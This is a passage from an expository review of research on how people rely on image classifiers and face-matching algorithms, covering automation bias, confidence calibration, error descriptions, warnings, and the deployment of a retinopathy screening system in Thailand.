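| Accuracy not stated | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Wrong only on pairs people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
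| Wrong only on pairs people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| Accuracy stated | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Accuracy not stated | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

Every accurate system helped, but no group did as well on average as the system it was using. People whose system was right 97.6% of the time knew that figure and could have matched it by copying every answer. They scored 83.5%, which is about 14 mistakes in 84 pairs. The system was wrong on only two of those pairs, so at least 12 of their mistakes came from overruling it when it was right.

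As a result, people missed much of the benefit of the system's accuracy. Those who used a 97.6% accurate system without similarity scores did about as well as those who used a 90.5% accurate system, although the better system made only a quarter as many mistakes.

Carragher and Hancock expected people to do best with the system that was wrong only on easy pairs, because people could correct its mistakes and follow it on the rest. At least 89% of people had judged each of those pairs correctly when working alone. But people judged these pairs less accurately when the system gave the wrong answer, and they still did worse overall than the system. Advice influenced people more on the hard pairs, whether it was right or wrong.

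The systems that were right 54.8% of the time had almost no effect on people's accuracy, even when people didn't know how bad the systems were. Carragher and Hancock suggest that people can sense a system's accuracy to some degree, perhaps by noticing mistakes on pairs they find easy. This agrees with the fall in trust in the mask study and with Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues' results for normal pairs. It also fits their results for hard pairs, where few mistakes were easy to notice.

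People who think well of the system improve more with its help. Carragher and colleagues reanalysed data from 101 people who had used the 97.6% system. Those who said they would choose a computer partner next time had improved by 12.9 points, compared with 5.6 for those who would prefer a person. The researchers had asked about this only after the task, so good results could have produced the preference. In a new experiment with 160 people and a 95% system, they also asked beforehand, and people who had more trust in automation relative to their confidence in themselves again improved more. On average, even the people who trusted the system did worse than the system alone, though a few got every pair right.

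Trusting the system helped because it was right 95% of the time, but the same trust would have hurt accuracy with the 5% machine and the hard pairs.

### Errors on clear pictures of similar faces

Researchers invented most of the systems' mistakes in these experiments, but Kokje and colleagues used mistakes that their software really made. In their first experiment, people did about 19% better when the software was right than when it was wrong. Some of this gap may not be due to the advice, because the few pairs that the software got wrong could also have been harder for people. Still, people followed many of the software's wrong answers.

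In another of their experiments, 75 people saw the software's similarity score as well as its answer in half of the blocks. The scores raised performance by only about 1% overall. They helped people accept correct answers but not reject incorrect ones, even though the incorrect ones tended to have scores near the cut-off. The scores also made people more certain of their decisions, including the incorrect ones.

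False matches, which tend to involve look-alikes, are the mistakes that matter most in high-security uses. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) collected false matches from four commercial algorithms that had compared clear, passport-style pictures of about 2,000 people. They sorted the pairs by the strictest threshold each would pass. The least similar pairs would pass a threshold that allows one false match in 1,000 comparisons, but not one that allows one in 10,000. The most similar would pass even a threshold that allows one in 100,000.

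The 801 untrained reviewers each judged nine of these look-alike pairs and three pairs of the same person. They caught some of the false matches, but fewer of those that passed stricter thresholds. A stricter threshold therefore makes false matches rarer, but the ones that remain are the hardest to catch. As with Geradts's synthetic twins, the pictures were clear, so reviewers could not use poor image quality as a sign that a match might be false.

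Performance also depended on which of the four algorithms had produced the false matches, although all four were about equally accurate. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that some algorithms suit human review better because people can see their mistakes more easily. It makes sense for buyers to test this, but each algorithm supplied only three pairs at each level of strictness, so one or two unusual faces could account for much of the difference.

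These reviewers may also have had an easier job than real reviewers, because they didn't see the algorithm's decision. In practice, a reviewer knows the system has declared a match. The mask studies suggest that this knowledge makes people more willing to say "same", which makes false matches harder to catch.

### Professionals

People who compare faces for a living aren't always good at it. In one earlier test described by Carragher and Hancock, passport officers did no better on average than untrained people, and individual officers scored from 57% to 95%. In another, software searched a database and returned the eight most similar faces. Passport staff who used such software every day made the wrong decision on more than half of the searches, and so did students.

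Forensic facial examiners, who compare faces slowly and feature by feature, are better at the task. Ng (2024), in *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, a doctoral thesis from Glasgow, tested whether this skill protects them from bad advice. The study compared 28 professionals, 17 of them facial examiners, with 28 novices of similar age and sex. For each of 40 pairs of faces, participants made a judgment, rated their confidence, saw a label from a supposed AI system, rated their trust in it and judged the pair again. Half of the labels were wrong.

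| | Professionals | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the label was right | 95.4% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy when the label was wrong | 71.8% | 68.2% |
| Trust when the label was right (0–100) | 55 | 72 |
| Trust when the label was wrong (0–100) | 35 | 52 |

Professionals were clearly more accurate than novices when the label was right. When it was wrong, their lead shrank to less than 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. Professionals trusted the system less than novices did, and both groups trusted wrong labels about 20 points less than right ones. Wrong labels still lowered the professionals' accuracy. Ng reports that professionals changed their answers for the worse on 8.8% of different-person pairs and 14.8% of same-person pairs, compared with 9.4% and 15.5% for novices.

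Ng found that wrong labels reduced sensitivity but left the criterion almost unchanged, and concluded that incorrect advice doesn't seem to affect bias. The apparent conflict with Barragan and colleagues' findings comes from how the two studies sorted their data. Barragan and colleagues compared pairs labelled "same" with pairs labelled "different", while Ng compared correctly labelled pairs with incorrectly labelled ones. Wrong labels push people towards "different" on same-person pairs and towards "same" on different-person pairs. These opposite shifts cancel out in *c* and appear as a lower *d′*.

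If we sort Ng's results by what the label said, the criterion shift is half the difference between *d′* for right labels and *d′* for wrong ones. For professionals, *d′* was 2.93 with right labels and 1.21 with wrong ones, so the shift was 0.86. For novices, the values were 2.23 and 0.99, so the shift was 0.62. The groups are too small to show that professionals are more easily influenced. Ng's values also can't be compared directly with those from the mask studies, because Ng averaged individual scores. But nothing in Ng's results suggests that expertise or lower trust protected the professionals.

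Other recent experiments on the use of these aids have mostly tested members of the public. In 2026, Kokje and colleagues still listed people who use such systems at work as a group for future study. Professionals may also perform better in the laboratory than at work, because they can take their time in the laboratory. Time pressure makes people rely more on the system, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, and border officers with a queue are under a lot of time pressure.

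Professionals' skill may be more useful when the system's answer can't influence their judgment. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) describes an earlier study in which combining the separate similarity ratings of one facial examiner and one algorithm produced no mistakes. The professionals in Ng's study had to weigh the label themselves.

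## Learning and being told which images a classifier gets wrong

Telling people how often an algorithm was right made little difference to how they matched masked faces. To use image quality well, people need to know more specifically which kinds of images the classifier tends to get wrong. They might learn this from experience or training, or be reminded of it when they decide. Most experiments on this used other cues, such as the style of a picture or the species of a bird, but they are still evidence of how readily people learn a valid cue and act on it.

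### Learning from experience

Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, used CAPTCHAs, the distorted strings of letters and digits that websites ask visitors to type to prove they are human. Each participant saw 60 CAPTCHAs and chose, for each one, whether to type the characters themselves or give the image to an AI, before seeing the AI's answer.

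The images came from four collections that looked different from one another, and the researchers had trained the AI on only two of them. Its accuracy therefore varied by collection, which made an image's look a valid cue to whether the AI had classified it correctly. Fukuchi and Yamada mixed the collections so that the AI was right about half the time overall.

Participants saw the AI's answer only when they chose the AI instead of typing the characters themselves. The answer appeared beside the image, so they could check it but not change it. This kind of feedback can preserve a mistaken belief, because someone who decides early that the AI can't read dotted images, and stops giving it any, will never find out if they were wrong.

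Of the 52 people in the main experiment, 45 left comments, and 21 of those named visual features that guided their choices, such as a blue background or dots. Most of the 21 correctly identified what distinguished the collections. Only six people mentioned the AI's confidence, which the screen displayed for some images.

There is less evidence that people acted on what they had noticed. Fukuchi and Yamada remark that people tended to give the AI the images with blue backgrounds, which it classified well, but they give no figures for each collection. In an earlier round with 151 people, the computer showed the AI's confidence at random, on anywhere from none to all of the images. The less often people saw it, the worse they were at choosing which images to give the AI, so what they had learned from the images' appearance evidently didn't fully make up for not seeing the AI's confidence.

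The people who commented had also seen the AI's confidence on some images, so they could have noticed that it was confident about blue backgrounds without checking its answers. They may also have been unusually attentive, because the researchers had excluded another 39 people for failing questions about the task.

The cue in this experiment was the style of the image, not its quality. Dots are a kind of noise, but the AI's weak spots came from gaps in its training, and a person could read many of the images that it got wrong. (People were right on 84% of the images they typed themselves.)

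Some patterns of failure are easier to learn than others. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested three properties that affect how well people learn where an AI fails: parsimony (how simply the failures can be described), stochasticity (how much failures vary at random among cases that fit the description), and dimensionality (how many features of each case a person has to consider). People worked best with an AI whose failures were predictable and simple to describe. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), few studies have compared different patterns of AI errors.

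"It fails on blurry pictures" is a very simple description of a classifier's errors, but it rarely lets people predict them reliably. In the invented example with 200 photographs, the classifier labels 70% of the poor ones correctly, so a volunteer who expects it to fail on them will usually be wrong. The difference in error rates would still be fairly easy to notice with complete feedback, since a volunteer who learned the right answers for ten clear photographs and ten poor ones would have about a 90% chance of seeing more errors among the poor ones. Getting that feedback is harder, because blur hides many of the errors that a user would otherwise notice.

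What people learn about a classifier's mistakes can also go out of date. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues warn that an update can make an AI more accurate overall but conflict with what its users have learned about its failures. This could easily happen with image quality. In the Irvine experiments, extra training on noisy images turned a classifier that was worse than people into one that was better. Someone who had learned to distrust the first version on noisy images would have been wrong to distrust the later one.

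### Describing where the AI fails

Telling people when the AI tends to be wrong would spare them from learning it by trial and error. Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman; Masalonis; and Bagheri and Jamieson all studied ways to teach operators which conditions make an automated aid unreliable, before today's image classifiers existed.

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested short descriptions of an AI's behavior, each shown on screen with the cases it applied to. They divided 225 people among three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. Within each task, one group worked alone, another saw the AI's answers, and a third saw the same answers with descriptions.

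Each person judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases but on only 3 of 10 cases from two weak spots. For reviews, the weak spots were very short texts and texts with more than three exclamation marks. For satellite images, the AI confused clouds with glaciers and meadows with golf courses. For birds, it confused two species of wren and two of woodpecker. The descriptions gave either the AI's accuracy on a weak spot or how often it confused the two categories.

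| Task | Overall accuracy with AI and descriptions, compared with working alone | Where the descriptions seemed to help |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | About 14 points higher | Ordinary reviews, where people followed the AI more |
| Satellite images | No significant difference | No clear benefit |
| Birds | About 8 points higher | Woodpeckers, where people corrected the AI |

The table compares people who had both the AI and the descriptions with people who had neither. A better test of the descriptions is to compare people who had both with people who had only the AI, and there was no significant difference in overall accuracy between those two groups in any of the tasks. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

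The description helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart when working alone, but did significantly worse when they saw the AI's answers without a description. With the description, they did about as well as they had alone. With satellite images, people were about 90% accurate alone and caught the AI's errors without a description.

The reviews are a better guide to what might happen with blurred photographs, because people working alone judged only 56% of them correctly. Knowing that the AI was probably wrong about certain reviews didn't improve people's accuracy on them. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the descriptions didn't give people enough to act on.

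In principle, people could have used them to score much higher. A review is either real or fake, so if the AI is right about a certain kind of review only 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who copied the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its answer on the others would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. The participants averaged less than the 73% they would have scored by copying the AI every time. People may need to be told what to do as well as how accurate the AI is.

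People who knew where the AI was weak seemed to rely on it more elsewhere, an effect of the descriptions that the researchers hadn't planned. A description of how a classifier handles blurred pictures might therefore be useful mainly because it encourages people to accept the labels on sharp ones. People with and without descriptions gave the AI about the same trust ratings, so the ratings didn't reflect this effect.

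Image quality wasn't the cue in any of the three tasks, although Cabrera and colleagues mention "images with low exposure" as an example of a group a description might cover. They recommend keeping descriptions short and reserving them for common or serious failures, because people start to ignore warnings that appear all the time. They also suggest issuing new descriptions with each update, which would help with outdated knowledge.

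### Training people on blurred road scenes

Only someone who already knows where an AI fails can write a description of its failures. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated this work in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, participants studied examples and wrote their own descriptions of where an AI was weak or strong. Only half of them wrote accurate descriptions, and those who did performed significantly better.

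The new method starts by recording how people answer without the AI and when they choose to use it. A program then places similar pictures close together in a mathematical space and searches for neighbourhoods where people would do better by following one rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore it". The gain from a rule is the number of extra pictures people would get right. If they now get 60 of 100 similar pictures right and would get 75 by always using the AI, the gain is 15.

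A language model then describes each neighbourhood in words. The program looks for pictures outside the neighbourhood that seem to fit the description and pictures inside that don't, and the language model uses them to revise the description. In one example, repeated rounds turned a general description of highways at night into one that specified light traffic.

In training, people judge an example from each neighbourhood, learn whether they and the AI were right, and then read the rule and look through similar pictures. At the end, they repeat the examples they got wrong.

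Mozannar and colleagues tested this on photographs taken from cars. Participants had to say whether each of 20 photographs contained a traffic light. The researchers blurred the photographs to make the task hard for people. The AI gave an answer, a confidence score and a box around any traffic light it found.

| Help | Accuracy | Pressed "Use AI Answer" | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | – | 5.4 |
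| AI, no training | 77.2% | 16.5% | 7.8 |
| AI, simpler training | 80.4% | 24.4% | 6.8 |
| AI, training with described rules | 82.6% | 25.5% | 5.9 |
| AI, described rules and on-screen recommendations | 79.9% | 66.5% | 7.6 |
| AI, on-screen recommendations only | 81.4% | 21.4% | 8.7 |

The AI alone scored 79%. People who trained with the described rules were 5.4 points more accurate than people who used the AI without training, and this was the only statistically significant improvement. They were also quicker.

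It isn't clear that the rules made the difference. The simpler training gave people examples and feedback but no descriptions, and it used a different method to choose the examples. Mozannar and colleagues point out that this simpler training didn't significantly improve accuracy. But accuracy differed by only 2.2 points between the two kinds of training, with a standard error of about 1.9 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. Practice with feedback may account for much of the benefit.

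People given both training and on-screen recommendations pressed the AI button far more often than people given only training, but their accuracy was, if anything, lower. In a second task, where people answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5, training had no effect.

Every road picture was blurred, so people couldn't use the presence of blur to decide which of the AI's answers to doubt. According to the researchers' GPT-4 summary of participants' comments, untrained people mostly relied on their own judgment and turned to the AI when a picture was too blurry. Trained people also used the AI when visibility was poor, but they considered other things too, such as the type of road and whether there were cars. As in the noisy-image experiments, people seem to have treated blur as a reason to use the AI rather than a reason to doubt it.

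Everyone in the experiment, trained or not, first read on a card that the AI, too, worked from a "blurry image", and that it was right on 62% of pictures with one to four traffic lights and 86% of pictures with none. These figures look hard to use, since someone who can't see whether there is a traffic light doesn't know which one applies.

However, the figures do show a difference between the AI's two answers, if we suppose that half the pictures contained one to four traffic lights and half contained none. Its "traffic light" answers would be right 62 times out of 76 (82%), and its "no traffic light" answers only 86 times out of 124 (69%). A driver could follow a rule like "be careful when the AI detects no traffic light", even in thick fog. It would make sense for other descriptions of image quality to include which answers to doubt when the picture is poor.

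### Prompts when a drone's view gets worse

*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) reports an experiment in which visible conditions predicted errors. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and checked for potholes at marked points, either by looking at a picture of the road themselves or by choosing an automatic inspection.

At the first six points, the weather was good and the automatic inspection was right 90% of the time. Then a thunderstorm began, the pictures became dark and foggy, and the inspection's accuracy fell to 50%. Of the experiments on learning and instruction described here, this one comes closest to using image quality as a valid cue. But participants also heard the thunder, and the screen showed the drone's current reliability, so we can't tell how much they would have learned from the pictures alone.

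Participants had other help. The instructions said that the automatic inspection was very reliable but that its reliability could change with the weather and the light. After each automatic inspection, participants saw the result with a picture of the road for three seconds. They were never told the right answer, but the picture gave them a chance to spot a mistake.

Some participants also received a prompt when they seemed to trust the drone too much. The computer counted a choice as over-trust if the person used the automatic inspection when they would probably have done better by looking themselves. The prompt appeared when a person made such a choice after already making one at either or both of the previous two points. It was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a drone with cartoon eyes, or the written message "This choice might not be a good idea."

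| Prompt | People | Inspected by eye, good weather | Inspected by eye, storm | Accuracy in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon eyes | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% |

Without a prompt, people inspected only slightly more of the road by eye, even though the automatic inspection had become no better than a coin toss. The rise, from 15% to 22%, wasn't statistically significant. All four prompts led people to inspect more by eye, and the written message worked best. Only the group that got the written message did significantly more inspections by eye in the storm than the group without prompts.

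The effect on decisions is less certain. The five groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy, although people who saw the written message were significantly better at telling roads with potholes from those without.

In the storm, people were right on 86% of the pictures they inspected themselves, so the fog had evidently not made the potholes much harder to see. Someone who inspected every point by eye could have expected to score about 86%, well above the most successful group's 72%.

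People may have known that the automatic inspection had become unreliable and used it anyway to save time. They had eight and a half minutes to inspect 22 points, and the researchers had expected an automatic inspection to take about 10 seconds and a manual one about 15. Okamura and Yamada suggest instead that people noticed the indicator but hadn't yet worked out how it should affect their choices. The main analysis of the storm covers only six points, so people might have adjusted with more time.

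We also don't know whether the written message taught people that bad weather was a warning sign. It appeared just after they had chosen the automatic inspection, so they could have obeyed it without thinking about the weather. The share of people who triggered it did fall, from 45% at the tenth point to 7% at the fifteenth. But the analysis doesn't cover a return to good weather, so we can't tell whether they would have gone back to the automatic inspection once it was reliable again.

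The prompts could help because people were better than the drone in the storm. The researchers had set it up this way, partly because people had beaten neural networks on blurred and noisy pictures in older tests. In the example with 200 photographs, where the classifier is better than people on poor pictures, the same prompts would do harm. A system that prompts its users therefore has to estimate their accuracy under the current conditions as well as its own.

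### General warnings

Telling people that an AI can make mistakes is much easier than finding out where it makes them. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such warnings in three experiments with 175, 198 and 243 people.

Participants classified pictures of invented tissue samples as positive or negative, according to whether most of the cells were dark or light. They judged 60 samples with advice from an AI and then another 25 without it. The advice was right for every mixture of cells except one. In the first experiment, it was always wrong about samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells. In the other two, it was always wrong about samples with 60% dark and 40% light cells.

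This pattern should have been easy to learn by Bansal and colleagues' standards, because it was simple and perfectly consistent. Participants also knew the rule for classifying the samples and could check the advice by looking. The table gives their error rates on the mixture that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What people were told | Errors with the AI | Errors after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
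| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Same warning, but no AI advice | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, people who had been told nothing about accuracy followed the bad advice more as the experiment went on. Afterwards, they estimated that 22% of the AI's advice had been wrong, close to the true 17%, but they had still accepted many of its errors.

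The warnings seemed to help in the first two experiments. The third repeated the second with an extra group that got no advice, and this time the warning made no significant difference while people were using the AI. Vicente and Matute argue that it still protected people afterwards. Once the AI was off, warned people did about as well as those who had never had its advice, while unwarned people did significantly worse than that group. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly, so this is weak evidence that the warning helped.

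None of the warnings mentioned the mixture of cells that the AI got wrong, so the experiments don't test whether a specific warning would have worked better. The cue to the AI's errors was this mixture, not image quality. The cue was related to difficulty, since the two colours were close to balanced, but the AI was always right about the opposite mixture, which was just as close. Someone who distrusted the AI on every difficult sample would have been wrong half the time.

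A general warning can't help people find the errors if nothing about the images predicts them. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), a study from Paderborn University, tested this situation with 131 people. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types, and others judged whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. They did the task alone in one session and with advice in another. The researchers generated the advice at random, so no feature of an image, including its quality, predicted when the advice was wrong.

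The advice was right about 90% of the time at first. Its accuracy then fell in steps to 45% before returning to 90%. Half of the instructions told people that the AI was good at the task but could make some errors. The other half also advised caution and said that some errors might be obvious and that human intuition was a useful guide to the rest.

The cautious instructions didn't improve people's performance. Correct advice raised *d′* by 1.4 for people who received these instructions and by 1.5 for the others, a small but credible difference. Incorrect advice lowered it by 0.64 and 0.68 respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups accepted the AI's advice about equally often.

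We should expect indiscriminate doubt to do a little harm. When 90% of the advice is right, a person who rejects some of it at random will, on average, reject nine correct answers for every wrong one. Doubt helps only if people can direct it at the errors.

People noticed when the advice got worse. Their trust ratings fell and their distrust ratings rose, but only after the advice's accuracy had dropped below 75%. (The paper's abstract reports the opposite, but its results clearly show this.) The ratings didn't recover when the advice improved, but people's performance did return to its earlier level.

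People in both studies got the warnings before the task began, and may have forgotten them or stopped thinking about them. *Interacting with fallible AI* cites a chatbot experiment in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen did reduce over-reliance. But the drone's reliability indicator was on the screen throughout the storm, and without a prompt, most people kept using the automatic inspection.

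## Systems that check their own input

In most of these experiments, people didn't treat a poor picture as a reason to doubt the classifier. A designer can instead have the software check the picture or its own answer, and either refer doubtful cases to a person or give no answer. This works only if the checks are accurate and the person who takes over can do better than the software.

### Quality scores and confidence scores

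Unlike a confidence score, which describes the classifier's answer, a quality score describes the image, so software can calculate it before the classifier produces a label.

An image's quality score and the classifier's confidence can differ. A sharp daylight photograph of a raccoon dog should get a high quality score, but if the wildlife software has no label for raccoon dogs, its confidence should be low. A photograph of a giraffe in thick fog is poor quality, but the classifier may need only the outline to identify the animal.

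The international standard for face image quality, ISO/IEC 29794-5, was revised in 2025. It defines an overall score from 0 to 100 for how useful a picture is likely to be for face recognition, and separate measures of qualities such as sharpness, lighting and head angle. The overall score helps an operator decide whether to accept a picture, and the separate measures show the photographer what to fix.

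NIST tests image-quality software by discarding the pictures with the lowest scores and measuring how much the rate of missed matches (false non-matches) falls. Software that does well on this test is good at predicting missed matches, but it may be no use for predicting false matches. It scores each picture without reference to the face that a system will later compare it with, so clear passport photographs of two look-alikes would both score well. A high quality score is therefore weak evidence that a match is correct.

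### A classifier that asks for help

In an earlier experiment, displaying AlexNet's confidence did not raise people's trust in it. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, from the California research company HRL Laboratories, modelled its experiment on that one to test whether a more accurate confidence score would raise trust.

An image classifier normally gives each possible label a probability, and the software reports the highest one as its confidence. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that this number matches how often the label is right. The HRL researchers therefore trained a second network to predict the classifier's mistakes. It takes in the features the classifier extracts from the picture and is trained to output 1 if the classifier's label is right and 0 if it is wrong. On test pictures, its scores were mostly close to 1 for right labels and close to 0 for wrong ones,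 while the classifier's own probabilities for right and wrong labels overlapped heavily.

Participants labelled 50 photographs with each version of the system. Both versions were right 80% of the time, but one used the ordinary probability as its confidence and the other used the second network's score. The screen showed each photograph with either "I Need Assistance" or "I Do Not Need Assistance", and participants had five seconds to decide whether to take over. They saw the classifier's label and confidence only afterwards, then rated their trust in it.

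In the first round, the system requested help whenever its confidence was below a threshold, which started at 50%. The threshold fell by 5 points when a participant ignored a request and rose by 5 when a participant took over without being asked. In the second round, a neural network controlled when the system requested help, using the classifier's confidence and an estimate of the participant's trust. The table shows the first-round averages.

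| Per 50 photographs | Ordinary probability | Learned self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Person took over although the classifier was right | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Person left a wrong label in place | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Accuracy of the final labels | 90% | 95% |

Trust was about 34% higher with learned self-assessment in the first round and about 52% higher in the second, which also had fewer mistakes of both kinds. The drop in mistakes suggests that learned self-assessment helped people rely on the classifier when they should, which matters more than average trust, as with AlexNet.

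The experiment awarded 100 points for each good decision about whether to take over and none for a bad one. The averages in the table convert to about 72 points with the ordinary probability and 87 with learned self-assessment. Someone who never took over would have scored 80. With the ordinary probability, which is a poor confidence score, people therefore scored lower on these decisions than if they had never taken over, although their final labels were more accurate.

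Each round had only eight participants, all engineers or scientists at HRL with AI experience. The differences were large enough to be statistically significant, but other users might respond differently.

The researchers also picked clear, high-contrast photographs of single objects, so participants couldn't use image quality to predict the classifier's errors. They could still use the type of object, because the classifier was right about only 50% of aeroplanes but 99% of ships. This was true of both versions, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

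Clear photographs also made it easy for people to help. The final accuracy is almost exactly what it would be if every label people typed were correct. With a blurred photograph, the system might rightly ask for help that the person could not give. The second network might also fail to recognise blur as a problem if its training included no blurred pictures. The HRL researchers acknowledge that no known method can guarantee accurate self-assessment, especially in unfamiliar situations.

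### When the confidence score is wrong

People rarely notice when a confidence score is too high or too low. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to choose which of three cities a photograph showed. People answered, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

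| Average confidence shown | People who noticed it was too low or too high | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | – | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 70% | 7.2 points |

When confidence was off by 10 points in either direction, people lost roughly 40% of the benefit of the advice. They rejected more good suggestions when it was too low and accepted more bad ones when it was too high.

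In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but their final results were not significantly better. They lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its confidence scores, and rejected more good advice, when they could have mentally added or subtracted 10 points. Correcting a confidence score before displaying it therefore seems better than displaying it with a warning.

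Blur makes a classifier's confidence scores harder to correct, because they can be accurate on clear pictures and far too high on damaged ones. This seems to have been the problem with the Irvine classifier that had never trained on noisy images. Subtracting the same amount from every score wouldn't fix it, so the developers would have to check the scores separately at each level of blur. The largest errors may be on the pictures that users are least able to judge for themselves.

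Even accurate scores may not change what people do. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested this with forecasts of rain and loan repayment. In the rain task, 150 people said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Making the forecast probabilities more accurate did not by itself bring people's decisions closer to the forecasts.

The researchers had expected this from prospect theory, an account of how people make risky choices. According to the theory, people treat a stated probability *p* as if it were

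$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

Nizri and colleagues used a value of *γ* = 0.71 for Americans, at which a stated 90% feels like about 79% and a stated 10% like about 17%. When the researchers exaggerated the displayed probabilities to cancel this effect, people's decisions followed the forecasts more closely. People rated their trust about the same for every version.

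People who follow a forecast more closely don't necessarily make better decisions, since there is no right answer to whether someone should cancel a picnic when the chance of rain is 40%. The method also has a drawback for image classifiers, because it would display something like 90% for labels that are right 80% of the time. Li and colleagues found that confidence 10 points too high made people accept more wrong answers.

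### Low confidence on familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Users can notice for themselves that a confidence display is informative. In *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, Meyers, Murry and colleagues (2025) had 130 people check a classifier's labels on photographs of cats and dogs. A green border meant the classifier was at least 80% confident, and a yellow border meant it was less confident. One group used a classifier whose confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and the other used one that was confident almost regardless of whether it was right. In written comments afterwards, the first group remarked that the classifier was accurate when it was confident at least four times as often as the second group did.

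A low score can have several causes, and a yellow border doesn't show which. *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025) compares two of them. Its 130 participants had 18 seconds to check each set of 15 labels, five of which were wrong. Half of the participants saw wrong labels on cats and dogs, which the classifier had trained on, and the other half saw them on animals such as squirrels, for which it had no label. All the wrong labels had yellow borders, so participants didn't need to check the labels with green borders.

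People who saw errors on unfamiliar animals felt they understood better how the classifier worked, and they corrected its errors slightly sooner. But they corrected fewer errors, an average of 4.25 out of 5, compared with 4.57 for people who saw errors on cats and dogs. Harris and colleagues suggest that the first group may have relied on the classifier too much and become complacent, because it had correctly flagged all of its errors on the unfamiliar animals. They also warn that such a small difference could be due to chance. The two groups were about equally willing to rely on the classifier in future.

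Many participants in both groups rechecked the green labels anyway, which wasted much of the time that the borders could have saved. One had realised that only the yellow labels were ever wrong but still didn't trust the classifier enough to skip the green ones.

When the classifier made errors on cats and dogs, participants had to guess why it was unsure, and one blamed "lighting, angle or breed". People therefore sometimes think of image quality as a reason for a classifier's errors, at least once a border has drawn their attention to the errors. Nothing on the screen confirmed the guess. A display that gave the reason would be more useful, because a new photograph may fix a lighting problem but won't help a classifier that has no label for squirrels.

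### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can eventually lead to blindness. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and results could take ten weeks. Google had developed a system that could detect signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, return a result within ten minutes.

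Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied the use of a deep learning system in 11 Thai clinics. They observed and interviewed nurses over eight months. The system rejected pictures below a certain quality to avoid unreliable results, and this excluded more than a fifth of all the pictures submitted.

Many of these photographs had blurred or dark areas that could have hidden signs of disease. The developers had trained the system on high-quality scans, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Beede and colleagues describe a conflict between the system's quality threshold and the photographs that clinics with limited resources could produce.

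At first, any patient whose picture the system rejected had to see a specialist, usually at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who didn't have a car or couldn't take time off work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought the rejected picture showed a healthy eye, and some retook or edited pictures to get them accepted. Slow internet connections added to the delays. Uploading a picture took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and one nurse complained of screening only ten patients in two hours.

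The researchers responded by changing what happened after the system refused a picture. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review the refused pictures together with the patients' medical records, and to refer only those patients who needed it. This spared some patients a journey without making the system accept worse pictures.

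*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022) reports that the system used in the Thai programme was 94.7% accurate at identifying sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients. It also led to referrals for 31.5% of patients, but that figure combines disease, poor eyesight and unusable pictures. A system that grades pictures very accurately can still create a lot of work by rejecting others.

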